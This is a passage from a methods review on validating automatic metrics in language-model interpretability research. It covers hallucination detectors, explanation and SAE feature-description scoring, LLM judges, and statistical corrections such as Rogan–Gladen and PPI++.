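With favourable labels, even answer length ranks in the top three in more than half of the tests. Judges also vary, and with a single judge the standard deviation of a detector's estimated AUROC could reach 0.04. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it. A gap of 0.02 measured with one judge is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

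### Newer tests with better controls

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) extends these concerns to benchmarks that supply both a right and a wrong answer. It tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. In four of them, the text given to the model included both answers. The control, a similarity score based on word counts with no access to the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose wrong answers ChatGPT wrote, and about 0.50 on the two benchmarks where models answered freely.

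This control can easily separate right answers from wrong ones because it compares them with the reference, and a detector with the same AUROC may be using different information. Still, a high AUROC on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a detector uses any information about truth. The result also weakens an argument in *The Illusion of Progress*, which uses HaluEval to show that wrong answers are longer in other tasks too. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, and the way it wrote them may explain the difference in length.

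On RAGTruth, a benchmark where people marked unsupported statements in model responses, every method that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used the same benchmark but ran each response and its source text through a separate language model, then trained a linear probe on that model's activations. Their four probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894.

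The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400 and tested on about 100. With 100 test responses, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is roughly 0.06, so they could have missed a modest signal. Their probes also had tens of thousands of input dimensions, which makes overfitting likely with so few training examples.

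Human labels remove the errors that ROUGE-L introduces, but length could still help a probe. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore measured how well length alone predicts the labels in each task.

| Task | Length alone | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.515 | 0.770–0.838 |
| Turning data into text | 0.482 | 0.861–0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.712 | 0.858–0.870 |

Length predicts no better than chance on the first two tasks, so it cannot explain the probes' performance there. It explains more of their performance on question answering, and a researcher who tested only that task would have found it harder to tell whether the probe had learned anything besides length.

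## Comparing written explanations

A factual question usually has one right answer, but two people can explain the same decision in different words, or give different reasons that are both good. Researchers still use similarity scores to evaluate explanations. Some compare a model's explanation with one that a person wrote, and treat a high score as a sign of quality. Others compare several machine-written explanations of the same thing, and treat a high score as a sign that the method is stable.

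### Likeness to a human explanation

An influential early case is *e-SNLI*, a dataset that Camburu and colleagues published in 2018. It contains pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote a short reason for each label, and Camburu and colleagues trained models to produce both the label and the reason.

Each test pair had explanations from three people, so Camburu and colleagues could use BLEU to score one person's explanation against the other two. The human explanations scored about 22.5 out of 100. One of their models scored about the same, and their best model scored higher, at about 27.6. But when Camburu and colleagues read the models' explanations for 100 test pairs, they found that, where the models had chosen the right label, about 35% of the first model's explanations and 64% of the best model's were correct.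 They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for judging explanations.

Later studies compared automatic scores with human ratings. For *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (2021), Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie collected explanations of diagrams that show how events affect each other's probability. People rated the explanations for clarity and informativeness, and BERTScore and BLEURT correlated more strongly with these ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. In *e-ViL* (2021), Kayser and colleagues asked people whether a model's explanation justified its answer to a question about an image. BERTScore and METEOR, an older metric that also matches synonyms, had the strongest correlations with these ratings, but even those were weak.

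*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), still uses SacreBLEU (a standardised version of BLEU) and BERTScore to compare explanations with human ones. It also evaluates explanations in other ways because it treats their quality as several separate properties.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Sun also lists utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve a goal, such as deciding when to trust the model. A readable and persuasive explanation that isn't faithful may give people unjustified confidence in the model.

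Similarity to a human explanation can support a claim about plausibility, but not about faithfulness. Suppose the first sentence of a pair is "A man plays guitar on stage" and the second is "The man is sleeping". A person might write that nobody can play guitar while asleep. Two models both answer "contradiction" and give exactly this reason. One compared the sentences, while the other learned that "sleeping" often appears in contradictions and ignored the first sentence. Only the first model's explanation is faithful, but both get the same similarity score because the score depends only on the text of the model's explanation and the human's.

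The score can even penalise a faithful explanation. If the second model wrote that it chose "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", its explanation would be faithful but would have little in common with the human one. Training a model to raise its similarity score would teach it to give the human reason, whether or not it had used it.

The person who wrote the reference was explaining why the label is right, and knew nothing about the model. A reference can instead describe the model itself. For example, a researcher could train a model to rely on a particular word, then compare the model's explanation with a description of that reliance. A good match would then be evidence that the explanation is faithful, provided the metric can distinguish the right word from a wrong one.

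### Descriptions of features

The second practice is common in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation *x* as a longer list of numbers *f*, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of *f* is called a feature, and researchers hope that it stands for a single concept. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model called the explainer reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In simulation, it predicts the strength of the activation, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it picks out the texts that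 activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. None of these scores requires a human-written reference description.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable these scores are for features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the explainer, or the wording of the finished description. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

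$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. The ICC is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time. It is 0 if two scores of one feature are no more alike than the scores of two different features, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table shows the results for Pythia and the average embedding similarity between descriptions of the same feature.

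| What changed | Similarity of descriptions | ICC, simulation | ICC, detection | ICC, fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (paraphrases) | 0.942 | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 |
| Draw of example texts | 0.892 | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 |
| Collection of texts | 0.840 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 |

Similar descriptions don't guarantee stable simulation scores. Drawing new examples produced more similar descriptions than switching explainers did, but the scores were much less stable, as measured by the ICC.

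For each draw, van der Ben and colleagues picked ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most, then generated and scored a new description. One feature's five descriptions all concerned formal or technical writing and had an average similarity of 0.883, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.316 to 0.707. These descriptions differ somewhat, since one mentions sections of academic papers and another mentions forum discussions. A second feature is a clearer case because three of its descriptions are identical as printed ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions") but scored 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008.

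No similarity metric could detect this instability, because the descriptions did not change. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the texts used for scoring. The paraphrase experiment supports this explanation, because it kept those texts fixed and the simulation scores were stable. Small samples may also contribute. Although the study defines the score over tokens, the printed simulation prompt asks for one prediction per text, and a correlation over a handful of texts would vary widely.

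Even unrelated descriptions probably get high similarity scores, which is another reason for caution. Depending on the collection of texts, the explainer described one Apertus feature as titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions or assembly code. These descriptions share no obvious concept, yet their average similarity was 0.814, so a score of 0.84 may indicate little agreement. Comparing descriptions of different features would have measured this baseline directly.

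### A shift shared by all features

The ICC of −0.021 exaggerates how much individual features changed from draw to draw. Pythia's average simulation score was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. If each feature's examples were drawn independently, averages over more than 200 features would be nearly equal. Apertus had almost the same pattern, with the same draws highest and lowest. Perhaps each numbered draw used the same random seed for every feature, and so selected the same positions in every list of 100 texts.

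The version of the ICC used for draws counts this shared shift as variation within features. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, both still very low. The rankings were also unstable, since the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

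When researchers compare SAE designs by their average scores, errors that differ from feature to feature mostly cancel out over hundreds of features, but a shift shared across features does not. The three SAE designs tested on Pythia had average simulation scores between 0.602 and 0.756, a much narrower range than the one between draws. If two studies tested different designs with different draws, the difference in draws alone could make one design look better.

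Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these procedural choices account for more of the variance than the SAE's design does. On Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance in simulation scores in their table (59% in their text), and the design for 2%. These shares also depend on the options they tested. For instance, one of the four text collections was source code, and including one so different makes the choice of texts look more important.

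Scores can also stay stable while descriptions change completely. For another Apertus feature, the four text collections led to descriptions of headings, physical properties, attributed statements and assembly code, which all scored between 0.677 and 0.823 in simulation. Each description may fit the texts it came from, but it is unclear how much a good score depends on the description.

### Good scores without a description

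*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) addresses this question with simple rules that do not depend on the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In texts that activate the feature, the software marks the most active tokens. In the other texts, it marks a fixed and usually larger number of tokens. It marked an average of 1.9 tokens in the activating texts and 3.6 in the others.

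A rule can therefore return "no" whenever a text has that fixed number of marks, and "yes" otherwise. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on activating and non-activating texts, so guessing scores 0.5. The rule scored 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. This rule needs the fixed number as an input. A version that infers the number from the marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The difference was inconclusive in a small set of runs for a Gemma model.

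Simulation data contain similar shortcuts. Neuronpedia cuts each of these GPT-2 texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating texts. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

Another shortcut comes from mixing strongly activating texts with random ones. A scorer can then do well by recognising which texts are active, without knowing which words activate the feature. Chen separates the two abilities:

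$$r=r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}+r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages, and $B$ and $\hat B$ are the shares of variance in the true and predicted activations that lie between texts. In OpenAI's data for 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, predicting each text's true average activation for every token in that text gives a correlation of 0.288. GPT-4, given the descriptions, reached only 0.160.

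A scorer does not necessarily use a shortcut that is present in the data. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the balanced accuracy of a Llama scorer fell by only 0.001, so the scorer had probably not been counting marks. Chen also does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. One scorer's ranking of 49 features had a correlation of 0.732 with its ranking on newly cut texts without the position shortcut. However, the test for distorted rankings was weak, because it also detected no distortion when Chen deliberately added a shortcut.

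Because of the shortcuts, a bad description combined with good data could still score well, so the score needs a baseline. One way to measure that baseline is to give the scorer descriptions of other features. On the newly cut texts, this test showed that both models were clearly using the descriptions. The average correlation for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers, was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019.

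Even a score far above this floor may be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Chen cites two 2026 studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that SAEs trained on random networks, or built with random feature directions, score close to ordinary ones. This is possibly because a network with random weights still represents different words by different vectors, so a feature can respond to one word and a description naming that word can be accurate. To claim that a feature reflects something the model learned, a researcher therefore also needs scores from an untrained copy of the model.

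### Embeddings of descriptions as a metric

Some studies use embeddings to measure the quality of descriptions. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a feature from its vector, the feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. They tested whether unrelated features receive similar descriptions, as happens when an explainer starts many descriptions with "technical terms related to". They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar vectors and counted how many were also among the 10% of all pairs with the most similar descriptions.

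| Source of descriptions | Share of distant pairs with very similar descriptions | Average similarity for distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

If the descriptions were unrelated to the vectors, the share would be 10%. The default descriptions are therefore worse than chance by this measure, which is surprising. The cosine between most pairs of vectors is probably near zero, so the least similar pairs would point in somewhat opposite directions. Such features may still concern the same subject, so similar descriptions of them could be correct.

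The comparison also favours SAEExplainer, which takes as input the vectors that define the distance, while Neuronpedia's explainers use example texts. Similar vectors would tend to lead SAEExplainer to similar descriptions, even wrong ones. The average similarity in the last column is even weaker evidence, since an explainer could lower it by writing unrelated nonsense for every feature.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a system that helps researchers find bad descriptions, compare each description with example texts. For a description *z* and an example *x*, their embedding score is

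$$\text{AUROC of }\cos\big(v(z),v(x)\big)$$

where *v* is the encoder, and the AUROC is for telling activating from non-activating examples. This is cheap because it needs no scorer. But it assumes that a description resembles the texts it describes. One feature in the study responds to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". An accurate description of that pattern has no particular reason to resemble a sentence about trains. A vague description of a topic could score better, especially because the non-activating examples are random texts that usually concern something else.

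DECODE also measures agreement between three explainers. It splits their descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar embeddings. A phrase gets full credit if all three explainers contributed to its group, and half credit if two did. Agreement is some evidence that a description is right, but the explainers may all make the same mistakes. Seeing which phrases the explainers share can also influence the people who check the descriptions. One of the three experts in the case study read the shared phrases before the examples, and later reversed three judgments.

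Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with fixed cutoffs on the scores. With these cutoffs, 58% of features with no coherent pattern counted as well explained. But the cutoff for a good description was an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 that guessing gives on each of the three metrics. A stricter cutoff might have excluded more of these features, so the result is weak evidence against the scores themselves.

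### Testing what an explanation predicts

A better test is whether an explanation lets a reader predict something they would otherwise get wrong. Detection and simulation already work this way. Another option is to have a language model write new texts from the description and check whether those texts activate the feature.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tests miss different mistakes. Suppose a feature responds to the names of flowers. The description "roses" is too narrow, so in detection it would miss texts about tulips, even though every text written from it would activate the feature. "Plants" is too broad. It covers all the activating texts, but many texts written from it would be about trees or grass. A researcher who uses only one of these tests will therefore favour descriptions with one kind of mistake.

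In an example from He and colleagues, a feature responds to verbs ending in "-s", according to a description generated by GPT-5. A text written from this description did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description mentions film titles containing "Hates", and a text with three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value stored on Neuronpedia. The word "Hates" is evidently important, but this text cannot show whether film titles matter, because it contains no "hates" outside a title. Texts that differ only in whether "hates" appears in a film title would test this.

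He and colleagues also used this kind of test to train SAEExplainer. They generated six descriptions of each feature, wrote texts from each description, and trained the explainer to prefer descriptions whose texts activated the feature strongly. After one round, the share of newly written texts that activated the feature rose by 26 percentage points. This gain partly reflects training on nearly the same measure, although the evaluation used different prompts. When they generated more candidate descriptions per feature, the share rose further, but the descriptions became worse at predicting how the feature affects the model's output.

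A feature's effect on output is better evidence because the explainer was not trained on it. He et al. amplified a feature while the model wrote text, then asked a judge which of three sets of texts matched the feature's description. The other two sets came from amplifying random features, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the judge chose correctly for 76.0% of SAEExplainer's descriptions and 69.3% of Neuronpedia's default ones. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 12.7 percentage points, so the improvement may be small.

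Researchers can apply the same idea to explanations of a model's decisions by asking a reader to predict the model's answer. But an explanation that begins "This is a contradiction because" gives the answer away. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase and colleagues therefore compared predictions with and without the explanation, and grouped cases for analysis by whether the explanation alone reveals the answer.

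Testing the model on well-chosen new inputs avoids some of this problem. In the example of the guitarist, a reader who believes the human-sounding explanation would expect the model to compare the two sentences. The researcher could test the pair "A man is asleep on a bench" and "The man is sleeping". The reader would predict entailment, but a model that relies on the word "sleeping" would answer "contradiction", which would show that its explanation is unfaithful. Ordinary test pairs may not reveal the difference, because the right reason and the shortcut often lead to the same answer.

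The result also depends on the reader. A capable reader may predict the model's answer from general knowledge and gain nothing from a faithful explanation, while a weak reader may fail to apply it. The researcher should therefore also measure how well the same reader predicts without the explanation, and with an explanation written for another example. Even a large gain shows only that the explanation helps predict the model's answers on the inputs tested. A false account of the model's reasoning can also improve predictions if it leads to the same answers.

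## Testing a metric on one's own data

A metric that works on news summaries may fail on steered answers or decoded activations, so researchers have to test it on the kind of text they want to score. They can find the worst faults by scoring a few dozen altered texts, then use a few hundred human labels to estimate how much the remaining errors distort a result.

Suppose a researcher claims that a steering vector makes a medical assistant advise against taking a drug. An automatic method finds this advice in 40% of steered answers and 12% of unsteered ones. The five steps below test whether this 28-percentage-point difference is accurate.

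### Step 1: Write the claim as a question people can answer

Labelers need a specific question, such as "Does the answer advise against taking the drug?", because "Steering changed the model's attitude to the drug" is too vague to label. Even the specific question needs rules for hard cases, such as an answer that only recommends asking a doctor, and for broken text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels "normal", "related to the target concept" and "corrupted", so a nonsensical answer doesn't count as a success.

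Two people should then label about 50 texts independently. If they often disagree, the question needs rewriting, because nobody can validate a metric against labels that people can't agree on. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

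An example in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) shows why correcting for chance agreement matters. An LLM judge, asked whether descriptions were faithful, agreed with human labels on 102 of 105 responses. But it had called every response faithful and missed all three inaccurate ones, so κ is zero.

Disagreement between people also affects how to interpret a judge's results. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), three annotators compared how strongly two answers emphasised a value. They agreed with each other at a κ of 0.41, while the judge agreed with their majority vote at 0.51. A majority vote is less noisy than one annotator's opinion and therefore easier to match, so the judge's higher κ doesn't mean that it was more reliable than a person.

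### Step 2: Plant known changes

The easiest way to test a metric is to deliberately damage good texts and check whether their scores fall. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for many metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. For translation, they scored one human translation against another, then added one kind of error at a time to the first and scored the damaged version against the same reference. A metric failed if the damaged texts did not score lower on average, or if the score did not keep falling as the damage increased.

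BERTScore failed a test in which He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries. Its recall fell, as it should, but its precision rose, probably because summaries of the same article overlap more at the beginning than at the end. The two changes cancelled out in the F1 score. ROUGE-L failed this test too. But every metric passed it on a dataset of mostly single-sentence translations, where the two human versions were very similar. A metric's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

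MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones using vectors from a language model, failed in a different way. The default version, which uses GPT-2, gave undamaged passages a score of 0.961. Replacing ten tokens at the start of each passage with random ones lowered the score only to 0.949, while the same damage at the end lowered it to 0.005. MAUVE takes its vectors from the last token, and GPT-2's vector for that token seems to depend mostly on nearby words. With vectors from RoBERTa, damage at the start lowered the score from 0.969 to 0.037. A researcher who used the default version to study steering could miss an effect limited to the opening sentence of the model's output.

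The table lists five changes that are useful in interpretability experiments.

| Planted change | What a score for content should do | Result in the tests by He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove "not" | Fall clearly | No failures listed |
| Swap two names | Fall clearly | No failures listed |
| Cut off the end | Fall further as more text is missing | BERTScore, ROUGE-L and GPT-2 MAUVE failed on some data |
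| Repeat the last few words | Not rise | BARTScore and perplexity rated the text as better |
| Paraphrase | Hardly change | Not tested |

A metric passes these tests if its average score falls at all, even if a harmless paraphrase lowers the score much more. The result for negation is therefore consistent with the drug example, where adding "not" lowered the sentence's ROUGE-L score by only 0.08.

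In a stricter test, the researcher writes a paraphrase of each text and a version with a different meaning, then counts how often the metric rates the paraphrase as more similar to the original. Choosing at random would pick the paraphrase 50% of the time. On the drug sentences, ROUGE-L and chrF both score the negated version far above the paraphrase. A metric that picks the paraphrase well under 50% of the time across many texts responds more to wording than to meaning. A language model can write the variants, but a person should check that each one keeps or changes the meaning as intended.

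Researchers can also search for changes that fool a metric. In a study by He and colleagues, a program looked for word substitutions that kept BERTScore high, and found that changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" in one translation raised the score by 0.28%. Such substitutions worked only on some sentences, so they don't show how often BERTScore misses a wrong number. The example is still a reason to test numbers separately if a claim depends on them.

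Passing all these tests does not make a metric valid. BLEU passed every translation test, although newer metrics follow human ratings more closely.

### When several metrics agree

Researchers often report ROUGE, BERTScore and embedding similarity together and treat agreement between them as confirmation. But ROUGE-L and BERTScore both failed to notice missing text in the summaries, so their agreement there would have been worthless. Metrics can also agree because they all respond to a confound such as length. For metric *j*, suppose

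$$\text{score}_j=a_j\cdot\text{meaning}+b_j\cdot\text{length}+\text{error}_j$$

If steering makes answers longer without changing their meaning, and every metric penalises length, all the scores fall and the metrics correlate with each other. If length contributes four times as much variance to each score as random error does, and meaning contributes nothing, the correlation between any two metrics is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

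A simple check is to treat word count as another metric. If it separates the two conditions as well as the similarity scores do, agreement among those scores is little evidence of a difference beyond length. The researcher can then compare only answers of similar length to see whether the difference in scores remains.

Agreement between metrics is more informative when they have different weaknesses. Tianxing He and colleagues tested UniEval, a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality. A fake summary that consisted only of the claim that it was coherent, consistent and relevant got an overall score of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for real summaries. ROUGE-L ranked them correctly, with 0.126 for the fake summary and 0.286 for the real ones.

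### Step 3: Label a sample from every condition

Planted changes show which errors a metric can make, but not how often it makes them on real outputs. To find out, the researcher draws a random sample of texts from each condition, mixes the samples, hides which condition each text came from, and has people answer the question from step 1. Two error rates matter:

- Sensitivity is the share of texts with the property that the automatic method identifies.
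- Specificity is the share of texts without the property that it correctly rejects.

The sample that people label has to be random, or the researcher has to correct for how it was drawn. If people label mainly the cases where two methods disagree, both methods will look worse than they are.

The researcher needs separate error rates for each condition because a method may work better on one than on the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this difference for two LLM judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. The table gives Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

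| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma 3 12B's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

On biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A judge's accuracy could differ just as much between steered and unsteered answers from one model, especially if steering makes the text repetitive or adds words related to the target concept without changing what the answer recommends.

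### Step 4: Correct the estimate

Once the error rates are known, the researcher can estimate the true rate in each condition. The observed rate includes correct detections and false alarms:

$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

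Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using results from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The table applies it to the invented example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 throughout.

| | Observed | Corrected, specificity 0.9 in both conditions | Corrected, specificity 0.75 on steered answers |
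|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 40% | 37.5% | 23.1% |
| Unsteered | 12% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Effect | 28 points | 35 points | 21 points |

If the error rates are the same in both conditions, the automatic method understates the effect. False alarms raise both observed rates, but the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*, which is 0.8 here. If the method raises more false alarms on steered answers, it overstates the effect. The observed rates are identical in these two cases, so distinguishing them requires the human labels.

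Using one set of error rates for both conditions can make the result worse than no correction at all. In the example where the true effect is 21 points, pooling equal numbers of labeled answers from each condition gives a specificity of about 0.83 and a corrected effect of 38 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 28. Fiedler found a worse error in the exam data, where correcting with shared error rates gave a confident estimate that one model was less accurate than the other when it was actually more accurate.

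Fiedler recommends checking how much *J* differs between the models before applying the same error rates to them. A difference is a useful warning sign, but error rates can differ even when *J* is equal. Suppose 20% of answers in both conditions have the property. If sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.75 in one condition, and the reverse in the other, *J* is 0.65 in both. The observed rates are then 38% and 23%, a difference of 15 percentage points even though the true rates are the same.

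The formula can also return a negative rate. If the method had found the advice in only 8% of unsteered answers, a specificity of 0.9 would give an estimated rate of −2.5%. This can happen by chance when the true rate is near zero, or because the estimated specificity is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, and set negative estimates to zero. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The paper notes that the correction assumes these error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs of comments.

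### Combining a few labels with many scores

The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate $\hat\theta$. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate in *n* automatically scored texts, and people have labelled $m_1$ texts with the property and $m_0$ without it, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

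More automatic scores shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the number of labels, and a low *J* magnifies all three.

In the example, suppose people label 200 answers per condition and the automatic method scores another 1,000. The corrected effect of 21 points then has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Comparing only the two sets of human labels would give a margin of about 6 points. The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the method's errors, not to measure directly how common the advice is.

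A better way to combine them is to start from the human labels and use the automatic scores to adjust for luck in which texts people happened to label:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar s_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human label and $\bar s$ the average automatic score. If the labelled texts have unusually high automatic scores, the estimate moves down. The weight λ depends on how well the scores predict the labels, and is near zero if they don't. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied this idea to text generation in 2018, and later work on prediction-powered inference developed it into a general method. One version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance.

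With the best λ, *m* labelled texts and *n* unlabelled ones, the variance is that of the human labels alone multiplied by

$$1-\frac{r^2}{1+m/n}$$

where *r* is the correlation between automatic scores and human labels on single texts. In the example, this reduces the margin from 6.2 to 5.4 points, the same gain as labelling about 64 more answers per condition. With a weak metric, the gain is small. Even with unlimited automatic scores, an *r* of 0.3 reduces the variance by only 9%. Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7% to 13% of the cost of human evaluation on summarization and question answering.

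This method also works with scores such as BERTScore, because λ converts them to the scale of the labels. If the metric favours one condition, the labels correct for that bias, provided the labelled examples are a random sample and the researcher makes a separate estimate for each condition.

The Rogan–Gladen formula still has an advantage when the labelled texts are not a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid if the property is more common in the labelled texts than in the full dataset, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A researcher could therefore label extra texts that have a rare property. For random samples, PPI++ is usually the better choice. Fiedler reports that Chen and colleagues found PPI++ more efficient than the formula in a 2026 comparison, and in Fiedler's own simulations PPI++ was more stable when the judge was poor.

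### Step 5: Test the difference

The researcher next has to decide what counts as one independent observation. Ten answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than answers to ten different prompts. With *N* prompts, *k* answers per prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of answers is about

$$\frac{Nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

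If *ρ* is 0.5, 1,000 answers to 100 prompts provide about as much information as 182 independent answers. A test that assumes all 1,000 are independent will make the results look far more certain than they are.

The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. A claim about one steering vector has to hold across prompts, while a claim about a steering method has to hold across concepts. Yang and colleagues therefore computed their confidence intervals by resampling concepts 5,000 times. A researcher who uses human labels to correct the estimates should resample those labels too, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the correction.

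When both conditions use the same prompts, a paired test removes the variation between easy and hard ones. The researcher first averages the scores for each prompt in each condition and takes the difference, $d_i$. Two simple tests use these differences:

- A paired bootstrap resamples the differences, and the middle 95% of the resampled averages gives a confidence interval.
- A permutation test flips the sign of each $d_i$ at random, as if the condition labels had been swapped. The *p*-value is the share of repetitions in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

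Very small experiments cannot reach significance in the second test. With five prompts there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.063.

A researcher can estimate the required number of prompts from a pilot study. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ at the 5% level, when the differences have a standard deviation of σ,

$$N\approx\frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

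With a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 126 prompts, and detecting 0.02 takes 785. In 2020, Card and colleagues estimated that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences gave only about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of 1 BLEU point. An experiment with 50 prompts that finds no significant effect may therefore provide little evidence about whether the effect exists.

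Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with every reasonable value of any cutoff. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three LLM judges rated how strongly the same responses expressed a concept, on a scale from 0 to 100. The judges ranked the steering settings similarly, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but their average scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. If a researcher counted every score above 50 as a success, the success rate could depend heavily on the choice of judge.

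The researcher can also use the human labels to check whether the corrected rates are consistent across cutoffs. The true rate does not depend on the cutoff, so if sensitivity and specificity are estimated separately for each cutoff, the corrected rates should agree within their margins of error. A researcher who uses labelled data to choose the best cutoff needs other labelled data to estimate its error rates, because the cutoff will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

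### How far to trust LLM judges

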